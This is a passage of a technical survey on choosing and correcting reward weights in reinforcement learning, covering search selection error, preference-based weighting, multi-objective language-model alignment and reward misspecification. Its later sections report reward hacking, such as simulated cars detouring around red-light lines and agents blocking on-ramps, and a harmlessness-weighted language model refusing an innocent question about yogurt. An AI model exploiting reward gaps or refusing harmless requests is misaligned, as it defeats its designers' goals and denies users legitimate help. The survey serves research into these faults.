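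In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed searches over the settings of ordinary machine-learning models to see how often a noisy search ends with a worse choice. Among searches that had found a measurable real improvement at some point, about 60% lost none of it to misleading scores. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried. They also cite earlier work in which holding back a separate selection set made results worse, because less data remained for the search. In simulation, a separate set only requires more computing time, because a simulator can always produce more runs, but trials on a physical robot are limited in the same way as data.

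### Shrinkage and lower bounds

Shrinkage corrects the winner's score without new runs by moving it towards the average of all the settings. Suppose the scores on a grid have a variance of 600, of which noise accounts for 200. The other two thirds reflects real differences between settings, so shrinkage keeps two thirds of the winner's lead. A winner that scored 82 above the average is therefore estimated to be 55 above it, as in the table. The variance should come from a grid or a random first generation, because later generations cluster around the early winners.

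This is a simple form of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which combines each estimate with a prior (a description of how the true values are likely to be distributed). Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the prior should come from. For instance, a policy that jumps between two gaits may produce two clusters of scores, and shrinking those towards their common average would make little sense. For online experiments, Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose adjusting the shrinkage to each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to the prior. Shrinkage also can't remove an error that all the settings share. In Hu and Tang's searches with 16 questions, shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points remained for particular combinations of model and task.

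A more cautious designer can rank settings by a lower confidence bound, the score minus a multiple of its standard error. This changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. An elite that averages 1,000 over 250 runs has a one-sided 95% bound of about 990, while a new setting that averages 1,010 over 50 runs has a bound of about 987, so the elite still ranks higher.

However, an ordinary bound is not valid for the winner of a search. In the worked example, it subtracts 23 from a lead of 47, leaving an apparent gain of 24 when there is no real gain. A bound that holds for all 1,500 settings at once subtracts about 56, which is enough to hide many real improvements. That bound is stricter than necessary when neighbouring settings share their errors. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a correction that is valid whatever the dependence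 between candidates.

### Held-out environments

Testing the winner on new seeds shows how it performs under the conditions of the search. If the robot will also work on other floors or in other buildings, the designer needs environments that neither training nor the search has used. Reveron-Fonseca held back 64 maps until he had fixed his analysis, then used them once. If a designer keeps adjusting the search after seeing the results on held-out environments, those environments become part of the selection.

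The precision of a comparison depends on the number of environments as well as the number of runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, estimating the gap between the two designs to within 5 points required 21 training seeds for a fixed set of 64 maps, but 178 for maps in general. For agents without memory, no number of seeds could give that precision for the average score on new maps, because 64 maps were too few.

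Held-out tests in a simulator also share the simulator's mistakes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts accurately on most data and the analyst evaluates it on a separate sample, yet the option the model ranks highest achieves nothing in reality. The optimisation picks an option in a region with little data, where the model is wrong. A search over reward weights can likewise find a gait that works only because the simulator misrepresents friction or ground contact. Fresh simulated runs will reproduce the high score, so the designer has to test the winner on the physical robot to find the error.

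## Choosing weights by hand, by a learned controller or from people's preferences

A designer can set the weights without an automatic search by watching the agent and adjusting them by hand, training a second network to set them, or inferring them from people's choices. Each approach still needs someone or something to judge the agent's behaviour.

### Tuning by hand on a real robot

Alegre and colleagues tuned AMOR's weights on a physical two-legged robot with 20 joints. They started with equal weights and had the robot dance on the spot. Its joints jittered noticeably more than in simulation. Raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter and brought the measured movements closer to the simulation.

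A double pirouette was harder, and an earlier controller with fixed weights could not perform it. The engineers changed the weights while the robot was running to see what each one did, and found that no single setting suited the whole motion. The robot needed a high weight on velocity at first to build up enough spin, then a higher weight on smoothness towards the end to come out of the turn cleanly.

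This tuning took about a day. A training run takes five days, so trying a handful of settings by retraining would take weeks. AMOR also needs one training run before anyone can tune it, so it saves time only from the second setting onwards.

Each training episode kept the same weights throughout, so the policy was never trained on weights that change during a motion. It learned to act as if the current weights would last, and therefore does not prepare for a change that the engineers have planned. The schedule still worked for the pirouette, but the engineers could only find that out by testing it on the robot.

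The engineers who tuned the robot also judged the result. They had joint measurements for the dance, but their main evidence for the pirouette is that the robot completed it, and they give no success rate. Because they tuned the weights on the real robot, simulator errors could not mislead them. But tuning by hand is laborious. AMOR's training data contains 2,084 recorded clips, and spending an hour on each would take about a working year.

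### A second network that sets the weights

Alegre and colleagues also trained a controller to choose the weights in simulation. This second policy takes the character's state and the motion to imitate as input, and outputs seven weights 50 times a second. AMOR stays frozen and acts on the weights it receives.

The controller's reward comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish simulated motion from recorded human motion. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a stretch of motion is recorded, the reward is −log(1 − D), which rises with D. Training AMOR on this reward had failed, but training the controller on it worked and took much less time than training AMOR.

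The researchers compared the controller with equal fixed weights on 80,000 random episodes of 30 seconds each. The average error in the joint angles fell from 10.02 degrees with fixed weights to 9.55 with the controller, or about 5%. They also trained a new discriminator for the evaluation, and its average log-odds that the motion was real rose from −18.02 to −15.48. The higher figure still means odds of about one in five million, so the discriminator easily recognised the simulated motion.

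Equal weights are also a weak baseline, because part of the gain may come from better average weights rather than from changing the weights over time. A baseline that fixes the weights at the controller's average for each motion would separate the two effects.

The chosen weights partly show what the discriminator rewards. The weights on accurate tracking spiked during two high punches, and the velocity weight rose at the start of a spin. However, the weights depend on how much motion the discriminator is given at once. With a window of 2 frames instead of 30, the controller put more weight on velocity and less on the lower body and feet.

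### Inferring weights from a choice between two runs

Few people could say that safety should count for 0.7 and speed for 0.1, but most can say which of two runs they prefer. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, and Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024), in *Promptable Behaviors*, both infer weights from such choices with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person with weights w prefers run A to run B:

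P(A over B | w) = exp(w · φ(A)) / [exp(w · φ(A)) + exp(w · φ(B))]

Here φ(A) is the list of component totals for run A. The person usually picks the run with the higher weighted reward, but makes more mistakes when the two rewards are close. Peschl and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(w) × P(answer | w)

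Suppose the warehouse operator's energy weight is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The operator watches an hour of Slow and an hour of Fast, and prefers Slow. At a weight of 1, Slow earns 6 and Fast earns 5, so the probability of preferring Slow is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%. The operator then compares Medium with Slow and prefers Medium.

| Energy weight | Probability at the start | Chance of choosing Slow over Fast | Probability after one answer | Chance of choosing Medium over Slow | Probability after two answers |
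|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 73% | 41% | 73% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 99% | 56% | 38% | 39% |

MORAL uses the mean of the distribution as its weights. Here the mean is 1.17, and with that energy weight the robot chooses Medium. No energy weight makes it choose Steady, so Medium is the best the operator can get by changing that weight. But the operator rejected Fast because of its six near misses. The model has no component for near misses, so it attributed the choice to energy use.

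The overall scale of the reward matters here, although it does not affect which policy is best. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the operator's answers would have almost no chance of being wrong under the model, and a single mistaken answer could rule out the correct weights. To reduce this risk, Peschl and colleagues rescale each reward component by the total that a policy earns when trained on that component alone.

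The program also chooses which questions to ask. For each candidate pair of runs, it calculates how much of the current distribution each answer would rule out on average and takes the smaller amount as the pair's score. It then asks about the pair with the highest score. In the example, Slow against Fast scores 0.41 and Slow against Medium scores 0.32, so the comparison with Fast comes first. The rule is flawed because two identical runs would score 0.5, the maximum, even though the answer would reveal nothing.

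### How many answers it takes

MORAL learns a reward function from each expert's demonstrations and then uses questions to set the weights between them. It keeps training the policy between questions. In one small grid world, an agent has 75 time steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. After 25 questions, it rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. A method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone needed 1,000 questions to rescue 5.62 people and spent only 12 steps on the fire. MORAL had an advantage because it also received demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

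A program answered all these questions consistently. In a second grid world, Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, and the mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the target priorities rose sharply. They also tried adversarial answers that always favoured the run with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both sets of demonstrations avoided them and so no weighting of the two learned rewards favours breaking them. This protection depends on every learned reward encouraging safe behaviour.

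Hwang and colleagues worked with a frozen policy and real people. Their simulated robot looks for objects in houses, and its reward has components for saving time, taking short paths, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. They inferred weights from comparisons and also from a single demonstration. For the demonstration, they found the weights under which the frozen policy would most probably have taken the same actions. They also asked ChatGPT to turn a written instruction into weights.

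In some comparisons, people chose between two groups of runs, each generated under its own set of weights. The table gives the similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts, where 1 means identical ratios. The win rate, which would be 0.5 by guessing, is how often five participants preferred the run made for the given scenario to a run made for a different one.

| Source of the weights | Similarity to expert weights | Win rate |
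|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 choices between single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 choices between groups of two | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 choices between groups of five | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One instruction, with ChatGPT reasoning step by step | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing groups worked better than comparing single runs, but it only reduced the number of answers users had to give, because all three comparison methods show the user 100 runs. The similarity scores are less impressive than they seem, since five equal weights already score 0.8 if an expert gives one component four times the weight of each of the others. The participants' judgements are better evidence, and they produce a different ranking of the methods. The written instruction came second in the participants' judgements but fourth on similarity.

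Neither measure covers whether the robot found the object, because Hwang and colleagues treated success as something every user wants. But the success rate was 60% with equal weights, 50% with safety prioritised and 68% with house exploration prioritised. These differences are uncertain with 100 test episodes per setting, but a user who prioritises safety may get a robot that finds the object less often.

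Hwang and colleagues also assume that a user's preferences stay constant. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues propose switching between trained policies as preferences shift.

### Whose preferences the studies measure

Many studies with human participants fix the true reward in advance. *CRED* (2026) set the weights for a navigation task, such as −5 for distance on asphalt and −0.1 on paved ground, and measured how well the inferred reward correlated with the true one. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) first watched three runs that were good under the true reward, then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. This design measures how accurately a method recovers a known preference, but not whether people would like a robot tuned to their own preferences.

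People do not always agree with a written reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short segments of robot motion, with each segment's total reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the segment with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

The format of the questions also affects the result. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared either pairs of runs or larger groups that they could explore on screen. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1,043, versus 648 for pairs, but the experts found pairs easier to use.

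People can also replace the fitness measure in an evolutionary search by ranking the candidates themselves. CMA-ES needs only a ranking, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) builds on it to learn from users' rankings of robot behaviour. Selection error remains, since a careless answer may put the wrong candidate at the top.

### Adjustable weights in language models

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often train it with reward models, which are networks that score a response for a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. If the training reward is a weighted sum of these scores, changing the weights normally requires retraining the language model.

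Rewards-in-Context (2024) uses supervised training on responses labelled with their actual scores, then puts the desired scores in the prompt. The user's weights must therefore be converted into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each score.

Rewarded Soups (2023) trains a separate copy of the model, θₘ, for each reward and averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

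The copies must share the same structure and starting point. Even then, the averaged parameters may not produce the best behaviour for the averaged reward.

Multi-Objective Decoding (2024) mixes the copies' predictions during generation. It raises each copy's probability for a token to the power of that copy's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a helpful copy starts its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, while a harmless copy starts with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90%. With equal weights of 0.5, the mixture gives "Sure" 40% and "Sorry" 60%. The drawback is that every copy has to run for every token.

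More recent work trains one model that takes the weights as input, much as AMOR does. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), the prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reinforcement learning maximises the matching weighted reward. After each batch, the paper's method, MAESTRO, shifts sampling towards the weights that currently give the lowest weighted scores. This makes the model less likely to score well on average but behave poorly under some weights. But some weights may give low scores because no model could do well under them, and extra training on those is wasted.

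The table compares the methods on harmlessness and helpfulness, using harmful prompts and a small 2023 model, LLaMA-2-7B. Bone Soups (2025) is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains its model copies on mixed rewards. Coverage measures how much of the space of outcomes a method's trade-offs match or beat. The next column gives the lowest weighted score across eleven weightings.

| Method | Models kept | Coverage | Lowest weighted score | Training time (GPU hours) |
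|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO's trade-offs were as good as or better than those from training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings, which took 101.9 GPU hours. Its advantage disappeared on summarisation, where its coverage (1.478) was practically the same as that of Bone Soups (1.470). The two reward models in that task barely conflict, so there is little to trade off.

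In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested how well averaging models can replace training at a new weight. They trained models at several balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged the two nearest to each new balance, and compared the result with a model trained directly at that balance. The mean gap between the averaged and directly trained models was 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 when the nearest existing model was used instead. Averaging was better overall, but its results still differed detectably from direct training in five of the ten comparisons. Each model came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

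Other methods keep the language model frozen and steer it with reward models that score each token as it is generated. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user sets a weight for each reward model. *MATO* (2026) argues that such reward models take substantial resources to obtain for each new objective, and instead accepts weighted objectives written in plain language, such as "use concise language". *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) resembles AMOR's controller in that it predicts suitable weights from each prompt, so the user does not have to supply them.

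### When reward models are the judges

All the language-model results above are scores from reward models, not human readers. To check whether the methods had merely adapted to particular scorers, Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

The new scorers also showed that the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer innocent questions. On a dataset with many such questions, models with a high harmlessness weight refused even a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The new harmlessness model penalised these refusals. A user who raised the harmlessness weight would get a less useful assistant that was no safer on such questions.

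Tsoi and Dönmez found that a trade-off can be partly an artefact of scoring. On a dataset labelled by GPT-4, none of their models improved both helpfulness and a second quality such as truthfulness. But the responses were up to 970 words long and full of repeated phrases. When the researchers generated new responses from the same models with repetition suppressed, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The new responses may have been better, or the scorer may just penalise repetition, and it would take an independent judge to tell which.

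### TORA: mixing plans at run time

Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, apply run-time mixing to agents that learn only from recorded data. They first train a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a plan of future states by removing the noise in small steps. They then fine-tune one copy for each reward component, using pairs of recorded segments labelled by which scored higher on that component. At run time, each copy i estimates the noise εᵢ in the current plan, and the planner removes the weighted sum:

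ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ

A separate network converts the planned states into actions. Adding a component requires fine-tuning one more copy and leaves the others unchanged, whereas AMOR would have to be retrained.

Li, Mustafa and colleagues prove that, for finished plans, the matching sum gives the distribution of plans that maximises the weighted reward minus a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour. The planner also applies the sum to noisy, unfinished plans, where it is only an approximation.

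The approximation worked well on four simulated robots, each tested under 501 weightings. TORA's coverage on Ant was 6.21, against 5.52 for the best earlier method that also trained without weights, and the two methods were about the same on the other three robots. TORA also roughly matched MODULI, a diffusion planner that takes the weights as an input during training, except on Ant, where TORA was slightly worse.

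For tasks with a safety limit, the researchers tried a range of weights on reward and safety cost, then kept the setting with the highest reward among those that met the limit. Because this is again a search on a measured score, selection error can make the chosen setting look safer than it is. The chosen settings kept the average cost below the limit of 1 on all six tasks, but on two of them it was 0.92 and 0.94, with only three random seeds. OASIS, a method that uses reward and cost as inputs during training, also met all six limits. TORA earned more reward than OASIS on three tasks, the same on one, and much less on the other two (0.42 against 0.76, and 0.16 against 0.60).

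## Missing and badly defined rewards that no reweighting can repair

A search, a controller or a person can only weight the reward components that the designers chose before training. If those components leave out part of the intended goal or measure it badly, which researchers call misspecification, better weights may not help.

### Wrong weights, wrong stand-ins and narrow scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported one of the first systematic experiments on misspecified rewards. In each of four simulated environments, they treated one reward as the true one and trained agents on altered versions, called proxies. They varied the network size, the training time, how fine-grained the available actions were and how noisy the observations were. They checked whether the true reward fell as the agents earned more proxy reward.

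They sorted the proxies into three kinds, shown here with warehouse examples.

| Kind | What is wrong | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights ("misweighting") | The components are right but their proportions are not | Energy counts for too little |
| Wrong stand-in ("ontological") | A component measures something other than what matters | Average speed replaces deliveries |
| Narrow scope | A component measures the right thing in only some places or at some times | Near misses count only in the loading bay |

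The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights, and for four of the five with a wrong stand-in or a narrow scope. This fits the idea that wrong weights are the milder fault, but with only nine proxies, a split at least this uneven in this direction would occur about one time in six even if the kind of fault made no difference. Pan and colleagues also built the proxies by hand, so the counts don't show how common each kind of fault is in practice.

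*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later reused these environments and described what some of the agents do. One agent controls a fleet of self-driving cars and should keep traffic flowing, but its proxy rewards average speed. It learns to block an on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but stops other cars from joining. Another agent sets pandemic rules under a proxy that omits the political cost of lockdowns, and it keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.

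Pan and colleagues class the lockdown proxy as a wrong stand-in, although omitting a component is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A designer about to train a new agent can raise that weight. After training, an omission is a different fault from a wrong weight, because the operator of a frozen policy can raise the weight only if the policy was trained with the component and takes its weight as an input.

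### Why weights cannot replace a missing component

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive its Medium pattern in two ways. Both make 14 deliveries an hour and use 7 units of energy, but the first passes close to people and causes a near miss, while the second keeps its distance. Both earn the same reward, 14 − 7w, at every energy weight w. On the operator's goal, D − 3N, the first scores 11 and the second 14. Changing w therefore cannot favour the safer way, and the robot will keep driving whichever way it learned in training.

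With any number of components, two behaviours that have equal totals on every component earn equal rewards under every weighting, even if one is far better for the intended goal. A wrong stand-in and a narrow scope both cause this problem, because the component gives the same total to outcomes the designer would want to distinguish.

Reweighting can sometimes repair wrong weights, because a correct setting at least exists, but an operator may not be able to reach it. The setting may lie outside the trained range, or the network may never have learned to respond to it. The best behaviour may also be one that no weighted sum selects, as with Steady in the warehouse.

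Lowering the weight on a faulty component can also limit the damage it does. If a reward for average speed makes the robot race around empty-handed, a lower weight on speed will slow it. But this doesn't add the incentive that was missing.

### When a related component can stand in

The strict argument covers behaviours that tie on every component, and real behaviours rarely tie exactly. Components are often correlated with a harm that the reward leaves out, so raising a component's weight may reduce that harm. In the warehouse, faster driving uses more energy and also causes more near misses. Although the energy component has nothing to do with people, raising its weight from 0.5 to 1 switches the robot from Fast to Medium, which cuts near misses from six an hour to one and raises the operator's goal from −1 to 11.

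Raising the energy weight further, above 4/3, makes the robot switch to Slow, which has no near misses but scores only 10 because the extra weight also reduces deliveries.

A stand-in is exact only under a strong condition. Suppose that N = aD + bE for every policy the robot could learn, where a and b are fixed numbers. Then

D − 3N = (1 − 3a)D − 3bE

and, provided that 1 − 3a is positive, an energy weight of 3b/(1 − 3a) expresses the goal perfectly. The relationship has to hold for every behaviour that training might discover, including ones that nobody has seen yet. A correlation measured on existing behaviours does not establish this.

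If the training building also had a shortcut through the staff canteen, a robot using it might make 13 deliveries with 5 units of energy and cause four near misses an hour. Its reward would be 13 − 5w, the highest of all for energy weights between 0.57 and 3. An operator who raised the weight from 1 to 2 to protect people would change nothing, because the canteen route is also the efficient one. Near misses would stay at four an hour and the goal at 1. Energy use was correlated with danger across speeds, but not across routes.

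### Red lights in Tartu

The driving policies that Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu had one badly defined reward component and lacked another. They tested the policies in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with every reward weight set to its trained maximum, so an operator could not have raised the red-light penalty without leaving the trained range. On one set of test routes, their Transformer policy still had a red-light infraction rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow's policy.

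They watched 110 of the Transformer policy's violations. In about 16% of them, the car exploited a gap in the definition of the penalty. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, and it penalises a car for crossing the line while the line is red. The car moved into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and drove through the red light without a penalty.

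Raising the red-light weight cannot fix this, because the penalty is zero on the route the car takes and any multiple of zero is zero. If anything, it makes the detour more attractive compared with crossing the line. A weight of zero would remove the reason for the detour, but the car would then have no reason to stop.

The policy also loses reward for driving against the direction of its lane. This should discourage the detour, so the case tests whether a related component can stand in. At the highest trained weight, the penalty is about 0.025 for each tenth of a second, assuming that the simulator measures direction against the lane the car is in. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would bring a penalty of about 0.5, compared with 1 for crossing a red line. Some cars still took the detour in the tests, although the lane-direction weight was already at its maximum.

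Training with a wider range of weights might allow a lane-direction weight high enough to stop them. But that weight would also discourage cars from using the oncoming lane to pass stopped vehicles, and the Tartu simulator places up to 48 of those near the roadside in each episode.

Most of the other violations, about 84% of the 110, occurred because the training penalty and CARLA define running a red light differently. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training penalty does not apply to this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction by then. Changing the weight has no effect on these cases either, and it is debatable whether they are bad driving.

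Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward treats them in much the same way. They do not explain the difference, but evidently an agent does not always exploit a gap in its reward.

### Stop signs and pedestrians

The Tartu policy had no reward for stopping at stop signs. The map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and Sisask and colleagues treated all these lines as yield lines because yield signs are much more common in the city. They did not penalise crossing them, since a car may cross a yield line when the way is clear.

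A review of recordings of 117 stop-sign violations found that in 62%, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to avoid collisions, which produced much of the caution that stop signs are meant to produce, but it had not learned to stop because of the sign.

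In a further test, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road, behind a stop line, would meet a car on the main road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The policy had learned some way of sharing the junction that works among copies of itself, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

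The policy treated pedestrians similarly. It received no reward for giving way to them and stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove across in front of them in 15% of the scenes and passed behind them in most others. Collision penalties can therefore replace part of a missing traffic rule, mainly the part that prevents crashes, but they don't cover who should go first, which other road users rely on.

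Changing the reward weights also cannot make up for missing observations. Sisask and colleagues left objects such as light poles out of the policy's inputs because CARLA's outlines of them extended over the road. The cars occasionally hit these objects, and no collision penalty can teach a policy to avoid objects it has no information about.

### Faults in the fitness measure

A search can go wrong even if the training reward is good, because the fitness measure may also be flawed. Wei and colleagues' distance score ignores up to ten falls in 50 runs and is zero if there are more, so it can rank an unstable gait above one that never falls.

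Suppose setting A never falls and covers 1,000 units in every run. Setting B covers 1,010 units when it stays up, but it falls in ten runs after an average of 400 units. B scores 1,010 and ranks above A. If the average included the distance covered in the runs that ended in a fall, B would score 888. One more fall would reduce B's actual score from 1,010 to zero, although its behaviour would hardly have changed.

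This probably did not distort the search on Walker2d much. The best region there had a larger weight on staying healthy, and a search that exploited the omission might be expected to lower that weight. But Wei and colleagues do not report how often the robots fell under the winning settings, so the published distances do not show whether they met the stated aim of running fast without falling. Counting every run at the distance it covered would have fixed the measure without any retraining.

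Driving benchmarks define good behaviour in conflicting ways. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, the score leaves out red-light violations, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Lowering Gigaflow's red-light weight makes its policy more likely to run red lights. A search for the best condition could therefore select one that makes the policy run red lights on nuPlan, but would probably select one that makes it stop on CARLA.

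Nobody has shown that this happened with Gigaflow. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used one policy on all the benchmarks, with no further training. Their appendices list the reward weights for the long self-play test but not for the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether the policy drove with the same priorities in each.

They also suggest choosing the weights that make the policy drive most like an ideal recorded driver. Such a measure could cover rules that nobody has written down, because a good driver follows them anyway. But it depends heavily on the recordings. A Waymo challenge scores simulated road users on how well they reproduce recorded traffic, and its collision check flags 3.4% of the recorded road users, and 30% of the recorded pedestrians, as colliding. A perfect score on that part requires simulated road users to collide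 wherever the recorded ones appear to. Choosing weights by their realism score could therefore favour ones that cause collisions.

A good fitness measure can partly compensate for a bad training reward. If the warehouse operator counts near misses during the search and scores each energy weight by D − 3N, the search picks a weight that produces Medium, the best behaviour the weights can produce.

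### When is it safe to improve a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether one reward can safely replace another. Two rewards are hackable, for a given set of policies, if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the first reward and reduces the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that increases one can never reduce the other.

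The warehouse reward fails this test at every energy weight. The operator's goal ranks Steady above Medium and Medium above Slow, but w must be at least 1.67 to avoid reversing the first comparison and at most 1.33 to avoid reversing the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies includes every policy that randomises its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards meet neither condition, some small change in those frequencies raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Restricting the set to policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid this.

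However, this result does not separate wrong weights from missing components. An energy weight that is 1% too high also makes a reward hackable, because the definition requires only that a harmful change exists, however small the harm and whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. In practice, a wrong weight differs from a missing component because it has a correct value that an operator can aim for.

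With a finite set of policies, some omissions are harmless in this sense. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where each clean room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 each, is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

This example also shows that reweighting can sometimes help when a component is missing. Suppose the reward gives 3 for cleaning the attic and 1 for cleaning the bedroom, and has no component for the kitchen. It ranks cleaning the attic alone (3) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together (1), though cleaning those two rooms is worth more. Setting both weights to 1 makes the reward unhackable without adding a kitchen component. The robot still gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen, so the change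 prevents a wrong ranking but does not achieve the whole goal.

### Omitted features that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omissions that do much more harm. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute can worsen others. The paper derives the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

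In a simple invented example, a robot divides an hour between three tasks, and the value of each task is the logarithm of the minutes spent on it. The reward counts only two of the tasks. Whatever positive weights those two have, the robot gets more reward by taking minutes from the third, so its time on the third task shrinks towards zero. As it does, the logarithm falls without limit, and so does the total value. Changing the weights only moves time between the two rewarded tasks.

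Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that outcomes improve if the reward refers to the full state of the world, or if the person keeps updating the reward as neglected attributes deteriorate. A reward-conditioned policy makes updates easy, but only for attributes that were reward components during training. The third task was not one of these, so an operator who notices the robot neglecting it has no weight to raise.

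### Constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. For example, the warehouse operator could require zero near misses. If the operator applies this rule only when searching over energy weights, the only acceptable behaviour available is Slow, which scores 10 on the goal, less than Medium. Suppose the operator instead trains a new policy to maximise D − E under the same rule. Two behaviours then qualify, Slow with a D − E of 6 and Steady with 6.2, so the policy learns Steady. Steady scores 12 on the goal, and only training can produce it.

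Constraints need careful definitions too. A rule against ever crossing a red stop line would still have let the Tartu cars drive around it. The operator also has to measure the quantity the rule limits.

Another approach limits how far the agent can depart from behaviour that people already accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a softer version, which trains on the faulty reward but penalises the agent when the states it visits differ from those a reference policy visits. Their own method, which repairs the reward instead, did better because the reference policies were too poor for staying close to them to produce good results.

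Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) had more success with recorded human driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They gave agents a reward of only +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. They also trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then penalised the agents for differing from that network. In tests among replayed human traffic, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, but off-road driving rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. These figures do not cover traffic lights or stop signs, where the Tartu policies most needed improvement. Sisask and colleagues nevertheless suggest adding human data for behaviour that is hard to express as a reward.

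### New components and retraining

The direct remedy for a missing or badly defined reward component is to add or rewrite it and train again. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car came from, and another for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Each new version of the reward requires another training run of eight to ten days on one high-end graphics card.

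Some reward components are hard to write at all. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this difficulty with that of writing contracts between people, which leave gaps because covering every case is impossible or too costly and because some terms can't be enforced. Some rewards are also impossible to implement with current engineering. The paper concludes that designers should expect and plan for a permanent gap between reward and goal.

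Changing the training environment is sometimes easier than changing the reward. Discounting lowers the value of later rewards, so an agent may prefer to run a long red light and accept the penalty. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and waiting one minute reduces it by 18%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less, so that agents with a high red-light penalty never gained by running them. The agents also waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

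Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate part of the repair by learning a correction g from people's preferences and adding it to the existing reward:

r_new(s,a,s′) = r_proxy(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′)

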